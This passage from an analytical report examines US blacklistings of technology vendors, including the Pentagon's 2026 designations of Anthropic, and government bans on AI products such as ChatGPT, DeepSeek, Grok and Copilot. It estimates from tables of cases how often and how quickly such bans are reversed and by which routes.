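| Hegseth's contractor ban, 27 February | Military contractors, from any business with Anthropic | Blocked 26 March | Found unlawful, 27 August | Not in force |
| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | Anthropic, from supplying national security systems | Blocked 26 March | Set aside 27 August | Not in force |
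| Section 4713 designation, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors, from using Claude in Pentagon work | Suspension refused 8 April | Upheld 25 September | In force |

For Pentagon work, the section 4713 designation covers everything the section 3252 designation covered and more, so Lin's ruling on the narrower one changed little for defence contractors. Kaspersky had the same problem when a statutory ban made it irrelevant whether the Homeland Security directive stood. Anthropic gained more than Kaspersky, because two of its four blacklistings went well beyond the Pentagon's own purchases. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the contractor ban, which had threatened Anthropic's commercial business with every firm that also sells to the military.

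### Dealings that carried on

The injunction allowed civilian agencies to use Claude again. In August 2025 the General Services Administration had announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. By the summer of 2026 the government was arguing in court that nobody had terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, and Lin replied that they had survived because of her injunction. Agencies may still choose other suppliers for ordinary reasons, so permission to use Claude does not show how many resumed using it.

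Claude Mythos, which Anthropic first announced on 7 April, did more than any court order to bring the government back to Anthropic. Anthropic briefed senior officials on it before the launch and later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. According to news reports from around that time, which Anthropic submitted to Lin, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to deploy it.

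If press reports are right, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using a new Anthropic model about six weeks after Hegseth excluded the company, while the section 4713 designation was in force. The 180-day removal period allowed existing uses to continue temporarily, but a new deployment is hard to describe as winding down. By this report's definitions, it would be a limited practical return without a reversal. The press coverage predates the September deadline, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced whether it finished removing Claude by then.

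Contractors have less freedom than the agencies to use Anthropic's products. In the California case, the Justice Department said that the section 3252 designation left contractors free to use Claude on work for other customers and, under a general licence, to write software for a Pentagon system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Those assurances concerned only section 3252. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

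Some customers left before any judge ruled. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the blacklisting. The company estimated that if all the measures returned, it would lose 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. That estimate included the contractor ban, so the section 4713 designation alone should cost it less.

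### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which a majority of the court's active judges must approve. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes the petition's four arguments. Anthropic contends that the panel majority's reading gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It says Hegseth skipped the required notice by invoking urgency in a single sentence, and that the Constitution required notice anyway. It adds that an American company now gets "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations". Finally, it argues that the panel majority overlooked direct evidence of retaliation in Hegseth's own words.

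Morse expects the full court to take the case, but on 20 November still described the petition as undecided. No ruling had surfaced by early December. A decision to rehear the case would not by itself readmit Claude, because the exclusion stays in place until judges suspend it or set it aside.

If the full court adopted Henderson's definition or found retaliation, it would probably set the designation aside, because better procedure could not fix either fault. A ruling for Anthropic on notice alone could leave it excluded, like Hesai, while the Pentagon corrects its procedure. Hegseth has already considered Anthropic's reply and refused to change his mind, so a second review would be unlikely to help.

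If the full court declines, Anthropic can go to the Supreme Court. The first yearly review under section 4713 is due by March 2027, but Hegseth called his decision final in February 2026, so a review by him is unlikely to lift the designation unless the two sides settle the contract dispute. A settlement is more likely than the public statements suggest. Lin found it plausible that the government would have quietly made a deal in March, after punishing the company in public.

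### How few designations there are to compare

Reuters called the blacklisting of Anthropic unprecedented, and the Yale Journal on Regulation describes section 4713 as rarely used. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the label more often goes to companies that officials suspect of ties to hostile governments. Governments used other legal instruments for the best-known exclusions of such companies, including those of Kaspersky, Huawei and ZTE.

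The first published order under the 2018 act reportedly named Acronis, a maker of backup and security software, in 2025. It is unclear whether that order still applies, so it cannot be counted as either a reversal or a lasting exclusion.

Other designations may be secret. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses about a designation, and a foreign supplier that never learns why it lost a contract has little basis for a lawsuit. Outsiders know so much about Anthropic's case partly because the Pentagon filed its whole record against the company publicly. Any count of designations is therefore a minimum and overrepresents vendors that are able and willing to challenge their designations.

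One of Anthropic's two designations was set aside and the other was upheld, but two such closely related cases are too few to give a reversal rate. Both involve the same vendor, dispute and defense secretary, and both outcomes could change on appeal. Anthropic also differs from most blacklisted vendors in ways that could make reversal more or less likely. It is American, so it has constitutional rights that Esquel and most Entity List companies lack, and parts of the government want its newest models. But the officials who excluded it objected to a term that Anthropic regards as part of its purpose, and it can't give that up as easily as Sandvine gave up its customers in Egypt.

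## Government bans on particular AI products

Governments have also banned individual AI products without blacklisting the companies that make them. Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, South Korea halted downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025, and three Southeast Asian countries blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026. All five bans ended within 72 days, after the companies changed the product or promised to. Several governments have barred DeepSeek from their own computers, mostly because Chinese authorities could access its data, and none is known to have lifted the ban.

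### Blocks on products the public uses

| Product | Government | Objection | Start | Access restored | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Italy | Privacy | 31 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 | 28 |
| DeepSeek | Italy | Privacy | 30 January 2025 | Not known | Not known |
| DeepSeek | South Korea | Privacy | 15 February 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 72 |
| Grok | Indonesia | Sexualised images | 10 January 2026 | 1 February 2026 | 22 |
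| Grok | Malaysia | Sexualised images | 11 January 2026 | 23 January 2026 | 12 |
| Grok | Philippines | Sexualised images | 15 January 2026 | 21 January 2026 | 6 |

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI responded by withdrawing ChatGPT from the country. They met on 5 April 2023. Over the next two days OpenAI wrote to offer changes and ask the Garante to withdraw the order, according to the regulator's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*. On 11 April the Garante gave the company until the end of the month to explain its use of personal data, let people exercise their rights over that data, and settle the legal basis for training on it. The regulator would suspend the order once OpenAI had done so, according to its *Limitazione provvisoria sospesa se OpenAI adotterà le misure richieste*.

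OpenAI met the deadline two days early. It published a page explaining which personal data it trains on (Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023)) and gave Europeans an opt-out form. The Garante still wanted an age verification system and a public information campaign, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. It continued its investigation alongside a European task force, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reported.

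South Korea's privacy commission objected that DeepSeek's app collected too much personal information and was unclear about passing it to third parties. DeepSeek paused downloads of the app while it worked with the commission, according to PBS's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025), but its website stayed available (Nover, *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*).

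On 24 April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent user data and prompts abroad without permission when it launched. Downloads resumed four days later, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025). DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy and published a Korean version but had accepted only some of the commission's recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

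The three governments that blocked Grok did so because people were using it to make sexual images, including images of real people without their consent. They presented the blocks as temporary and corrective, according to a commentary from RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies. Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) reported that the Philippines restored access after the developer promised to remove the image-manipulation tools. Malaysian officials met representatives of X, the social network that carries Grok, on 21 January. Malaysia lifted its block two days later, after X confirmed that it had put the required safeguards in place, according to the state news agency Bernama.

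Indonesia was the first country to block Grok and took the longest to restore it. X gave the ministry a written commitment covering limits on certain features and procedures for handling incidents (MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026)). The ministry then let Grok resume on "a conditional basis and under strict supervision" (the Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026)).

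These governments mostly accepted partial fixes or promises and kept the power to act again. Some of the reversals were closer to suspensions than formal removals, since Italy committed only to suspending its order and Indonesia attached conditions. This made little difference to users, who regained access to the product either way.

DeepSeek did not cooperate when Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, asked which personal data it collected and where it stored them. It answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI had met the regulator within a week over an objection to ChatGPT that was no easier to fix. The Garante is not known to have lifted the order against DeepSeek.

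### Microsoft Copilot in the House of Representatives

The US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, on 29 March 2024. Its chief administrative officer, Catherine Szpindor, cited "the threat of leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services", according to The Star's *US Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot, Axios reports* (2024). Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Copilot Use Banned in House Amid AI Data Concerns* (2024) reported that her office removed Copilot from the House's Windows devices and blocked it.

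The House's ban on Microsoft Copilot covered only the commercial version. Microsoft was planning a more secure set of tools for government, and the House was still reviewing the government version, according to The Decoder's *US House of Representatives bans Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot for congressional staffers*. On 17 September 2025, 537 days after the ban, the House announced that it would adopt Copilot with "heightened legal and data protections" (Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025)). FedScoop reported that technical staff had been testing it since June and that the rollout began as a year-long pilot.

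The House could return to the product by adopting a version with better protections, so it did not have to decide that the banned version was safe. Much of the delay probably came from developing, reviewing and buying the new version, since nobody in the House seems to have objected to Microsoft itself.

A ban can also apply to only one version of a product. In June 2023 the House barred staff from using the free version of ChatGPT but allowed limited use of the paid one, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). The ban on the free version is not known to have ended.

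Some reported bans on a product are really general rules. In January 2025 the US Navy warned its personnel against using DeepSeek, then explained that it was restating existing limits on all public generative AI tools, including ChatGPT (TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*). The warning should therefore not be counted as a ban on a named product.

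### DeepSeek on government devices

DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025, and governments began barring it from their own devices within weeks.

| Who imposed the ban | Start | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Government agencies |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Federal government systems and devices |
| South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries | February 2025 | Ministry computers |
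| US Commerce Department | 18 March 2025 | Staff devices |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | Government devices |
| US Congress | 18 December 2025 | Pentagon systems and contractors |
| US Department of Homeland Security | 24 July 2026 | Federal civilian agencies |

Texas, New York, Virginia and other American states also banned DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025. *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), written by lawyers for Inside Global Tech, compares the concerns to those behind the federal restrictions on Huawei and calls the pace remarkable. The Czech ban followed a warning from the country's cybersecurity agency that DeepSeek "almost certainly" collects and stores users' chat histories and device details, according to *Defending Against DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from the Washington think tank FDD.

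The US federal government was slower. On 7 February 2025, two House members introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, but the first statutory ban came only in December, in section 1532 of a defence act, which names DeepSeek and its affiliate High Flyer (AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*). The section requires the Pentagon to remove their AI from its systems, but the defence secretary can waive this case by case for purposes such as research and security testing, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

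The Homeland Security order, issued under the same 2018 supply-chain act that contains section 4713, extended the exclusion to civilian agencies. These agencies had to stop buying DeepSeek's products at once, and either remove the ones they had or ask for an exception within 60 days. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the order also applies to contractors serving federal agencies. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

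DeepSeek could probably resolve some of the department's objections by patching its iPhone app, in which security researchers had found critical vulnerabilities, and by collecting less information when users open an account. But it could not change the Chinese legal system, which the department said gives the state extensive access to private companies' infrastructure.

Keeping the data in America would not satisfy the order either. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so an American supplier can run one on its own servers without sending anything to China. The department excluded these products on the grounds that the models themselves might contain malware. The order lets agencies request exceptions if they have a compelling justification, but Bot Mutiny mentions nothing DeepSeek could do to end the ban. As with the waivers for Huawei equipment, an exception would help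 the customer far more than the vendor.

### How the bans compare by reason

| Reason | Bans | Ended | Median time to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy or harmful content | 6 | 5 (83%) | 25 days |
| Data security terms not ready | 2 | 1 | Too few to say; Copilot took 537 days |
| Foreign control | 7 | 0 | None has ended; the oldest has lasted 22 months |

The first median includes Italy's order against DeepSeek, a censored case. That order has already outlasted the other five, so the median is 25 days, halfway between the third and fourth shortest (22 and 28 days). The second row covers the House's bans on Copilot and the free version of ChatGPT. The third row leaves out the American states, none of which is known to have lifted its ban.

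Bans over fixable faults seem to end much sooner than bans over foreign control. The newest ban in the third row had lasted 134 days by 5 December 2026, longer than any of the five lifted blocks. But the seven bans have been in force for only about ten years combined. By the same calculation as for the Covered List, if the annual removal rate were 30%, there would be about a 5% chance (e^(−0.30 × 10)) that none had ended. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from close to zero to about 30%.

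Counting each ban separately also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All seven bans in the third row concern DeepSeek, so a single event, such as a change in its ownership, could affect them all. The three Grok blocks came from one fault, which X dealt with in all three countries within a few weeks. If those blocks are counted as one case lasting 22 days, the first row has four cases, three of which ended, and the median doubles to 50 days.

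The reason for a ban is also hard to separate from whom it affects. All five bans that were quickly reversed covered products the public used, and all seven lasting bans cover governments' own devices. Blocking a product for the public inconveniences many people, who may complain or find ways around the block, whereas a ministry can buy another chatbot.

South Korea's regulator let the public download DeepSeek again after 72 days, but the three ministries that blocked the chatbot on their computers that February are not known to have unblocked it. The vendor's nationality alone therefore did not prevent public downloads. The ministries either had different objections from the regulator's or had less to gain from lifting their bans.

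Copilot is the best evidence that the reason for a ban also matters. It too was banned from government devices, but nobody objected to its owner, and it returned about 18 months later, once better terms were available. Even a fixable problem can therefore keep a product out of government for a long time. TikTok's ban from American federal phones, which did concern foreign control, ended after more than three years, and only once ByteDance had given up control of the American app.

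Anthropic's cases only partly fit the division by reason. Commerce lifted its order on Fable and Mythos, which concerned a technical safeguard, after 18 days, but the Pentagon has excluded Claude for nine months although Anthropic is American. In March 2026, Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) contrasted the treatment of the two companies. In June, Commerce was still holding off on adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, according to Awesome Capital's blog post *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). A ban can thus persist because the vendor cannot meet the government's terms or because it refuses them, as Anthropic did with the "all lawful uses" clause and DeepSeek did in Italy.

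The share of bans lifted is probably too high, because a ban is more likely to be reported if it ends. The Grok blocks drew international coverage both when they began and when they ended, but a regulator that keeps a little-known chatbot offline has nothing new to announce. If five more blocks over privacy or content had gone unreported and were still in force, the share lifted would fall from 83% (5 of 6) to 45% (5 of 11).

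Some bans also begin without public notice. The Homeland Security order was nearly three months old when the department published it, and if the 60 days for requesting exceptions ran from July, they had already passed. Others may end unannounced when an agency replaces an old device policy. Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, lists the Commerce Department's device ban as still in force with no revocation date, which could mean either that the ban continues or that nobody reported its end.

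## Combining the cases: how often, how fast and by which route

The technology vendors in the earlier sections have faced 55 American blacklistings with known start dates, and 15 of those have formally ended, 13 of them within a year. Few blacklistings that lasted longer than a year have ended.

### Which cases count

A case is one vendor under one US federal instrument, so Huawei counts as three cases, one each for the Entity List, section 889 and the Covered List. Subsidiaries are counted as part of their parent's case. The blacklisting must have begun before November 2026, with a start date known at least to the month. Each case runs until formal removal or 5 December 2026, and a blacklisting with no reported removal counts as still in force.

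This rule excludes bans by other governments, which use different legal routes, and bans on whole product categories, such as foreign drones. It also excludes rules for the devices of a single department or chamber of Congress, and listed organisations that do not sell technology, such as India's nuclear research centres. The order requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok is excluded because it did not itself bar anyone from dealing with the company.

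How to count a few cases is a matter of judgement. Defense Secretary Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic counts as one measure with the section 3252 designation he announced in the same post. The January 2021 order against eight Chinese apps also counts as one measure. Judge Lin's August ruling for Anthropic is not final, so the two measures it covers count as suspended. ZTE's temporary licence of 2016 counts as a suspension, but Huawei's narrower licence of 2019 does not.

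In the last column, "at removal" and "at suspension" mean that trade could lawfully resume at that point, which is often the best available evidence that it resumed in practice.

| Vendor | Instrument | Start | First suspension | Formal removal | Route | Blacklisted again | Practical return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine | Law naming it | Dec 1988 | None | Dec 1991 | Expiry | None known | At removal |
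| ZTE | Entity List | 8 Mar 2016 | 24 Mar 2016 | 29 Mar 2017 | Settlement | Apr 2018 | At suspension |
| ZTE | Denial order | 15 Apr 2018 | None | 13 Jul 2018 | Settlement | Aug 2018 | At removal |
| TikTok | Executive order | 6 Aug 2020 | 27 Sep 2020 | 9 Jun 2021 | New government | Dec 2022 | Never left |
| WeChat | Executive order | 6 Aug 2020 | 19 Sep 2020 | 9 Jun 2021 | New government | Jan 2025 (its owner) | Never left |
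| Eight Chinese apps | Executive order | 5 Jan 2021 | None | 9 Jun 2021 | New government | None known | At removal |
| Xiaomi | Pentagon's old list | 14 Jan 2021 | 12 Mar 2021 | 25 May 2021 | Lawsuit | None known | At suspension |
| Luokung | Pentagon's old list | 14 Jan 2021 | 5 May 2021 | Jun 2021 | Lawsuit | None known | At suspension |
| AMEC | Pentagon's old list | 14 Jan 2021 | None | Jun 2021 | New government | Jan 2024 | At removal |
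| AMEC | 1260H list | 31 Jan 2024 | None | Dec 2024 | Lawsuit | None known | At removal |
| Sandvine | Entity List | Feb 2024 | None | 21 Oct 2024 | Agency review | None known | At removal |
| Atempo | Entity List | Sep 2025 | None | 21 Aug 2026 | Agency review | None known | At removal |
| Arrow China | Entity List | Oct 2025 | None | 10 Nov 2025 | Agency review | None known | At removal |
| WuXi AppTec | 1260H list | 8 Jun 2026 | 7 Aug 2026 | 9 Nov 2026 | Lawsuit | None known | Unclear, as some customers had left |
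| Anthropic | Commerce order on Fable and Mythos | 12 Jun 2026 | None | 30 Jun 2026 | Settlement | None known | 1 Jul 2026 |
| TikTok | Law on federal devices | Dec 2022 | None | None | | | Aug 2026 |
| TikTok | 2024 law | 24 Apr 2024 | Jan 2025 | None | | | Jan 2025 |
| Anthropic | President's directive | 27 Feb 2026 | 26 Mar 2026 | None final | | | Partial, spring 2026 |
| Anthropic | Section 3252 | 3 Mar 2026 | 26 Mar 2026 | None final | | | None |
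| Anthropic | Section 4713 | 3 Mar 2026 | None | None | | | Limited, if press reports are right |
| Huawei, Hikvision | Entity List | May and Oct 2019 | None | None | | | None |
| SMIC, DJI | Entity List | Dec 2020 | None | None | | | None |
| Kaspersky (2 cases) | Entity List; Commerce sales ban | Jun 2024 | None | None | | | None |
| DJI | 1260H list | Oct 2022 | None | None | | | None |
| Hesai, YMTC | 1260H list | 31 Jan 2024 | None | None (Hesai relisted the same day) | | | None |
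| CXMT, Tencent | 1260H list | Jan 2025 | None | None | | | None |
| Alibaba, Baidu | 1260H list | 8 Jun 2026 | None | None | | | None |
| Kaspersky | Homeland Security directive | Sep 2017 | None | None | | | None |
| DeepSeek | Homeland Security order | 24 Jul 2026 | None | None | | | None |
| 13 companies | Covered List | Mar 2021 to Jul 2026 | None | None | | | None |
| Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision, Dahua | Section 889 | Aug 2018 | None | None | | | None |
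| Kaspersky | Section 1634 | Dec 2017 | None | None | | | None |
| DeepSeek | Section 1532 | Dec 2025 | None | None | | | None |

After five of the 15 removals, the government blacklisted the same company again. Of the 32 vendors in the table (counting the eight apps as one), nine are no longer under any of the blacklistings listed there.

### The raw share and the survival curve

Governments have reversed 15 of the 55 blacklistings, a raw share of 27%. This share counts DeepSeek, which Homeland Security excluded in July 2026, as not reversed, although it has had less than five months to get off. Ten of the 40 blacklistings still in force are less than a year old. Some of the 40 will end later, so the raw share understates how many blacklistings are eventually reversed.

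A survival curve corrects for this by using each case only for as long as anyone has been able to observe it. For each period after the blacklisting, n is the number of cases still in force and under observation at the start, and d is the number removed during the period. The share that remain blacklisted through the period is 1 − d/n. Multiplying these shares together gives the proportion still blacklisted at time t:

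S(t) = product of (1 − d/n)

| Time since blacklisting | In force at start (n) | Removed (d) | Censored | 1 − d/n | S(t) at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 months | 55 | 3 | 0 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| 3–6 months | 52 | 5 | 4 | 0.904 | 0.855 |
| 6–12 months | 43 | 5 | 6 | 0.884 | 0.755 |
| 1–2 years | 32 | 1 | 2 | 0.969 | 0.732 |
| 2–3 years | 29 | 0 | 5 | 1.000 | 0.732 |
| 3–4 years | 24 | 1 | 1 | 0.958 | 0.701 |
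| Over 4 years | 22 | 0 | 22 | 1.000 | 0.701 |

Three of the 55 blacklistings ended in the first three months (those of Anthropic's models, Arrow China and ZTE in 2018), so the share still in force was 52/55, or 0.945. Five more ended in the next three months, which lowered the share to 0.945 × 47/52 = 0.855. Another four, including Alibaba's, were still in force in December 2026 but were less than six months old. They don't count as removals, but they are left out of the next row, which starts with 52 − 5 − 4 = 43 cases.

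The curve puts the chance of formal removal at about 24% within a year, 27% within two years and 30% within four. Because there are so few cases, the 90% range for the first-year figure is wide, from about 15% to 34%.

The 15 removals took a median of 155 days, but that figure covers only vendors that were removed. The estimated share of vendors still blacklisted never falls to half, so these data give no median time to removal for blacklisted vendors in general.

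The method assumes that censored cases have the same prospects of reversal as cases observed for longer, which is doubtful here. Of the 22 blacklistings more than four years old, 16 rest on an act of Congress or the Covered List. Alibaba and Anthropic, which are suing over recent Pentagon decisions, look more like the vendors that left their blacklists early.

### From an annual rate to a chance

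Many sources give only a rate for a whole list. If vendors leave at a steady annual rate h, the chance that a given vendor has left by year t is 1 − e^(−ht). The raw removal rate for names on the Pentagon's 1260H list was about 5% a year between January 2025 and June 2026. The update before that gives a similar figure, since The Washington Times counted six removals from a list of about 134 names. At 5%:

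- within 1 year: 1 − e^(−0.05) = 4.9%
- within 5 years: 1 − e^(−0.25) = 22.1%
- within 10 years: 1 − e^(−0.50) = 39.3%

If 5% of the remaining names leave each year, slightly less than 25% would be gone after five years, because a name that has left cannot leave again. Half would be gone after about 14 years.

The formula works only if the removal rate is steady, and in the pooled cases it is not. The 55 cases add up to about 180 vendor-years, so 15 removals give an average rate of 8.3% a year. At that rate, the formula gives an 8% chance of removal within one year and 49% within eight, while the survival curve gives 24% and 30%. The average rate is much too low for the first year and much too high for later ones.

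| Period | Removals | Vendor-years | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 13 | 45 | 29% |
| After the first year | 2 | 135 | 1.5% |

The removal rate drops after the first year partly because the bans that last are mostly statutes. But it also drops among the 32 cases that are neither statutes nor on the Covered List, from 56% a year in the first year to 2.4% a year afterwards. The only removal in this group after the first year was ZTE's in 2017, 21 days past the first anniversary of its listing.

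### Results by instrument

The next table converts each instrument's average rate into a chance of removal in one year. The 90% range leaves out rates so low or so high that they would produce the observed count, or a more extreme one, less than 5% of the time.

| Instrument | Cases | Suspended | Formally removed | Vendor-years | Chance of removal in an average year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential orders, and Commerce orders outside the Entity List | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5.6 | 59% (30–85%) |
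| Pentagon lists | 12 | 3 | 5 | 17.1 | 25% (11–46%) |
| Entity List | 9 | 1 | 4 | 31.8 | 12% (4–25%) |
| Supply-chain-risk designations and Homeland Security orders | 4 | 1 | 0 | 11.1 | 0% (0–24%) |
| Laws naming a company | 10 | 1 | 1 | 61.1 | 2% (0.1–7%) |
| Covered List | 13 | 0 | 0 | 53.4 | 0% (0–5%) |
| All | 55 | 9 | 15 | 180.1 | 8% (5–12%) |

The ranges are wide, but those at the top and bottom of the table do not overlap. A single official can withdraw an order, and officials withdrew five of these seven orders. Among the 23 cases under named-company laws and the Covered List, there has been one removal in about 114 vendor-years, Toshiba Machine's, on a date Congress had fixed in advance.

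The row for supply-chain-risk designations and Homeland Security orders combines cases of different ages. Most of the row's vendor-years come from Kaspersky's nine years under the Homeland Security directive, while Anthropic's two designations and the DeepSeek order are all less than a year old.

Suspension is much quicker than formal removal. Courts or officials suspended nine of the 55 blacklistings, after a median of 52 days. Six of the nine later ended formally, typically about six months after the suspension. The other three are the 2024 law on TikTok and the two Anthropic measures before Judge Lin. Counting suspensions as reversals raises the share of vendors that got relief within three months from 5% to 18%, and within a year from 24% to 32%.

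### When there are only a few cases

Xiaomi, Luokung and WuXi AppTec all got off a Pentagon list after winning an early injunction. Three out of three is 100%, but nobody should conclude that a fourth winner is certain to get off. A common correction, which dates back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Laplace, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With s successes in n cases, the estimate for the next case is:

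(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession gives 4/5, or 80%, for the three injunction winners. It gives 1/12, or about 8% over four years, for the ten companies that have been on the Covered List for at least four years, none of which has left.

The formula requires cases that have all had the same time to succeed, so the estimate for removal within a year includes only blacklistings that began at least a year ago. Of these 43, 11 ended within a year, and the formula gives an estimate of 12/45, or 27%. This is close to the survival curve's 24%.

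The formula starts by assuming that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so its estimates are too high where better evidence exists. For a company newly added to the Entity List with no track record, it would give 1/2. It also doesn't correct for a biased sample. All three known settlements led to removal, but failed talks seldom become public, so the formula's 80% would overstate the chance that a vendor's negotiations succeed.

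### Competing routes

Once a vendor leaves a blacklist by one route, it can't leave by another, so statisticians call the routes competing risks. Xiaomi won in court in March 2021, but it would probably have come off the list anyway, because President Biden's administration replaced the whole list that June. The routes can be compared by dividing each one's removals by the same total of vendor-years, here the 45 from the first year.

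| Route | Removals in first year | Later removals | Median time to removal | First-year rate | Chance of leaving this way within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | 4 | 0 | 5 months | 9% (3–20%) | 8% |
| New government | 4 | 0 | 8 months | 9% (3–20%) | 8% |
| Agency review | 3 | 0 | 8 months | 7% (2–17%) | 6% |
| Settlement | 2 | 1 | 3 months | 4% (1–14%) | 4% |
| Expiry | 0 | 1 | 3 years | 0% (0–7%) | 0% |
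| All routes | 13 | 2 | 5 months | 29% | 25% |

The rates add up to the total, and the chances do too, apart from rounding. A route's chance is its share of the total rate multiplied by the chance of leaving by any route. For lawsuits:

4/13 × (1 − e^(−0.29)) ≈ 0.08

Calculating the chance of leaving by each route as if the others did not exist gives figures that are too high, and the error grows with time. If the first-year rates lasted for five years, the separate chances for the four active routes would be 36%, 36%, 28% and 20%, which add up to an impossible 120%. The correct chance of leaving by any of the four would be 76%.

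The table averages across vendors that have different routes to reversal. A company on the Entity List has little recourse to the courts, and no agency can lift a statutory ban through a settlement. A company on the 1260H list can ask the Pentagon to reconsider, as DLA Piper notes, but none of the Pentagon cases here is known to have ended through a request alone.

The new-government route is available only when the presidency changes hands, and all four of its removals date from the first half of 2021. Vendors blacklisted late in a president's term probably benefit more from it. *Temporal Graph Theoretic Analysis of Geopolitical Dynamics in the U.S. Entity List* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that Entity List campaigns against Russia, Iran and China were usually weakest in an administration's first year and peaked towards the end of its term, so a new president tends to inherit many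 recent listings. But an incoming administration does not always drop them. In 2025, President Trump's administration withdrew none of the six listings in the earlier comparison.

Some removals could also be assigned to a different route. The Pentagon removed AMEC in 2024 after the company sued but before any judge had ruled, so that removal could count as agency review. Luokung won an injunction but came off the list only when Biden's administration replaced it, which could count as a change of government. Reclassifying both would cut the lawsuit route from four removals to two, and raise agency review to four and new government to five. The ranking of the routes is therefore much less certain than the total number of removals.

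### Famous vendors and whole lists

Across the Entity List cases, there were four removals in 32 vendor-years, or about 12.6% a year. The rate for the whole list is far lower. Lei and colleagues used software to extract the changes announced in 405 Federal Register notices, and counted 3,547 additions, 1,192 revisions and 69 removals by March 2025. Commerce had removed about 1.9% of the names it had ever added.

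An annual rate also needs the size of the list in each year, which is only partly known but can be bracketed:

- The list has grown faster in recent years than in its early ones. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, puts additions at 110 a year in 2017–19 and 507 a year in 2022–24. Its average size since 2000 must therefore be less than half of the final 3,478 names, which means at most about 43,500 name-years. The rate is at least 69 ÷ 43,500, or 0.16% a year.
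- The Japanese bank MUFG counted nearly 2,500 names in July 2023, in MUFG's *Higher Friction Geopolitics* (2023). That is about the middle of 2022–24, so those three years alone make about 7,500 name-years. The rate is at most 69 ÷ 7,500, or 0.9% a year.

The removal rate has probably fallen further since. The earlier estimate of 0.2% a year for January 2025 to November 2026 assumed a list of 1,300 names, the number of Chinese firms added since 2013. But the list covered more than 3,400 entities in September 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *U.S. expands entity list to counter military support and trade diversion*. Five removals in 23 months from a list of that size is about 0.08% a year.

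The famous vendors left the Entity List at least 13 times as fast as the average name. The gap is smaller for the 1260H list, where two removals in 16 vendor-years give a rate of 12.5% a year, compared with 5% for all names. But most of the removals behind that 5% were of subsidiaries, and the rate for parent companies was only 0.4%.

Much of the gap comes from how cases become known. Sandvine, Arrow China and Atempo are in the table because Commerce removed them, and few people follow a small distributor that stays on the list. The other six Entity List vendors were already well known when Commerce listed them. Commerce removed only ZTE from that group in about 30 vendor-years, a rate of 3.3% a year. This is the fairer figure for a vendor whose listing makes headlines, since nobody chose these six for how their cases ended.

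Lawsuits explain part of the gap on the Pentagon's lists, because the companies that sue are a small group with large American interests and often a good case. On the Entity List, prominence itself may also make reversal more likely. ZTE had American suppliers that wanted its orders and a government that raised its case in trade talks, while a front company that buys parts for a weapons programme has neither.

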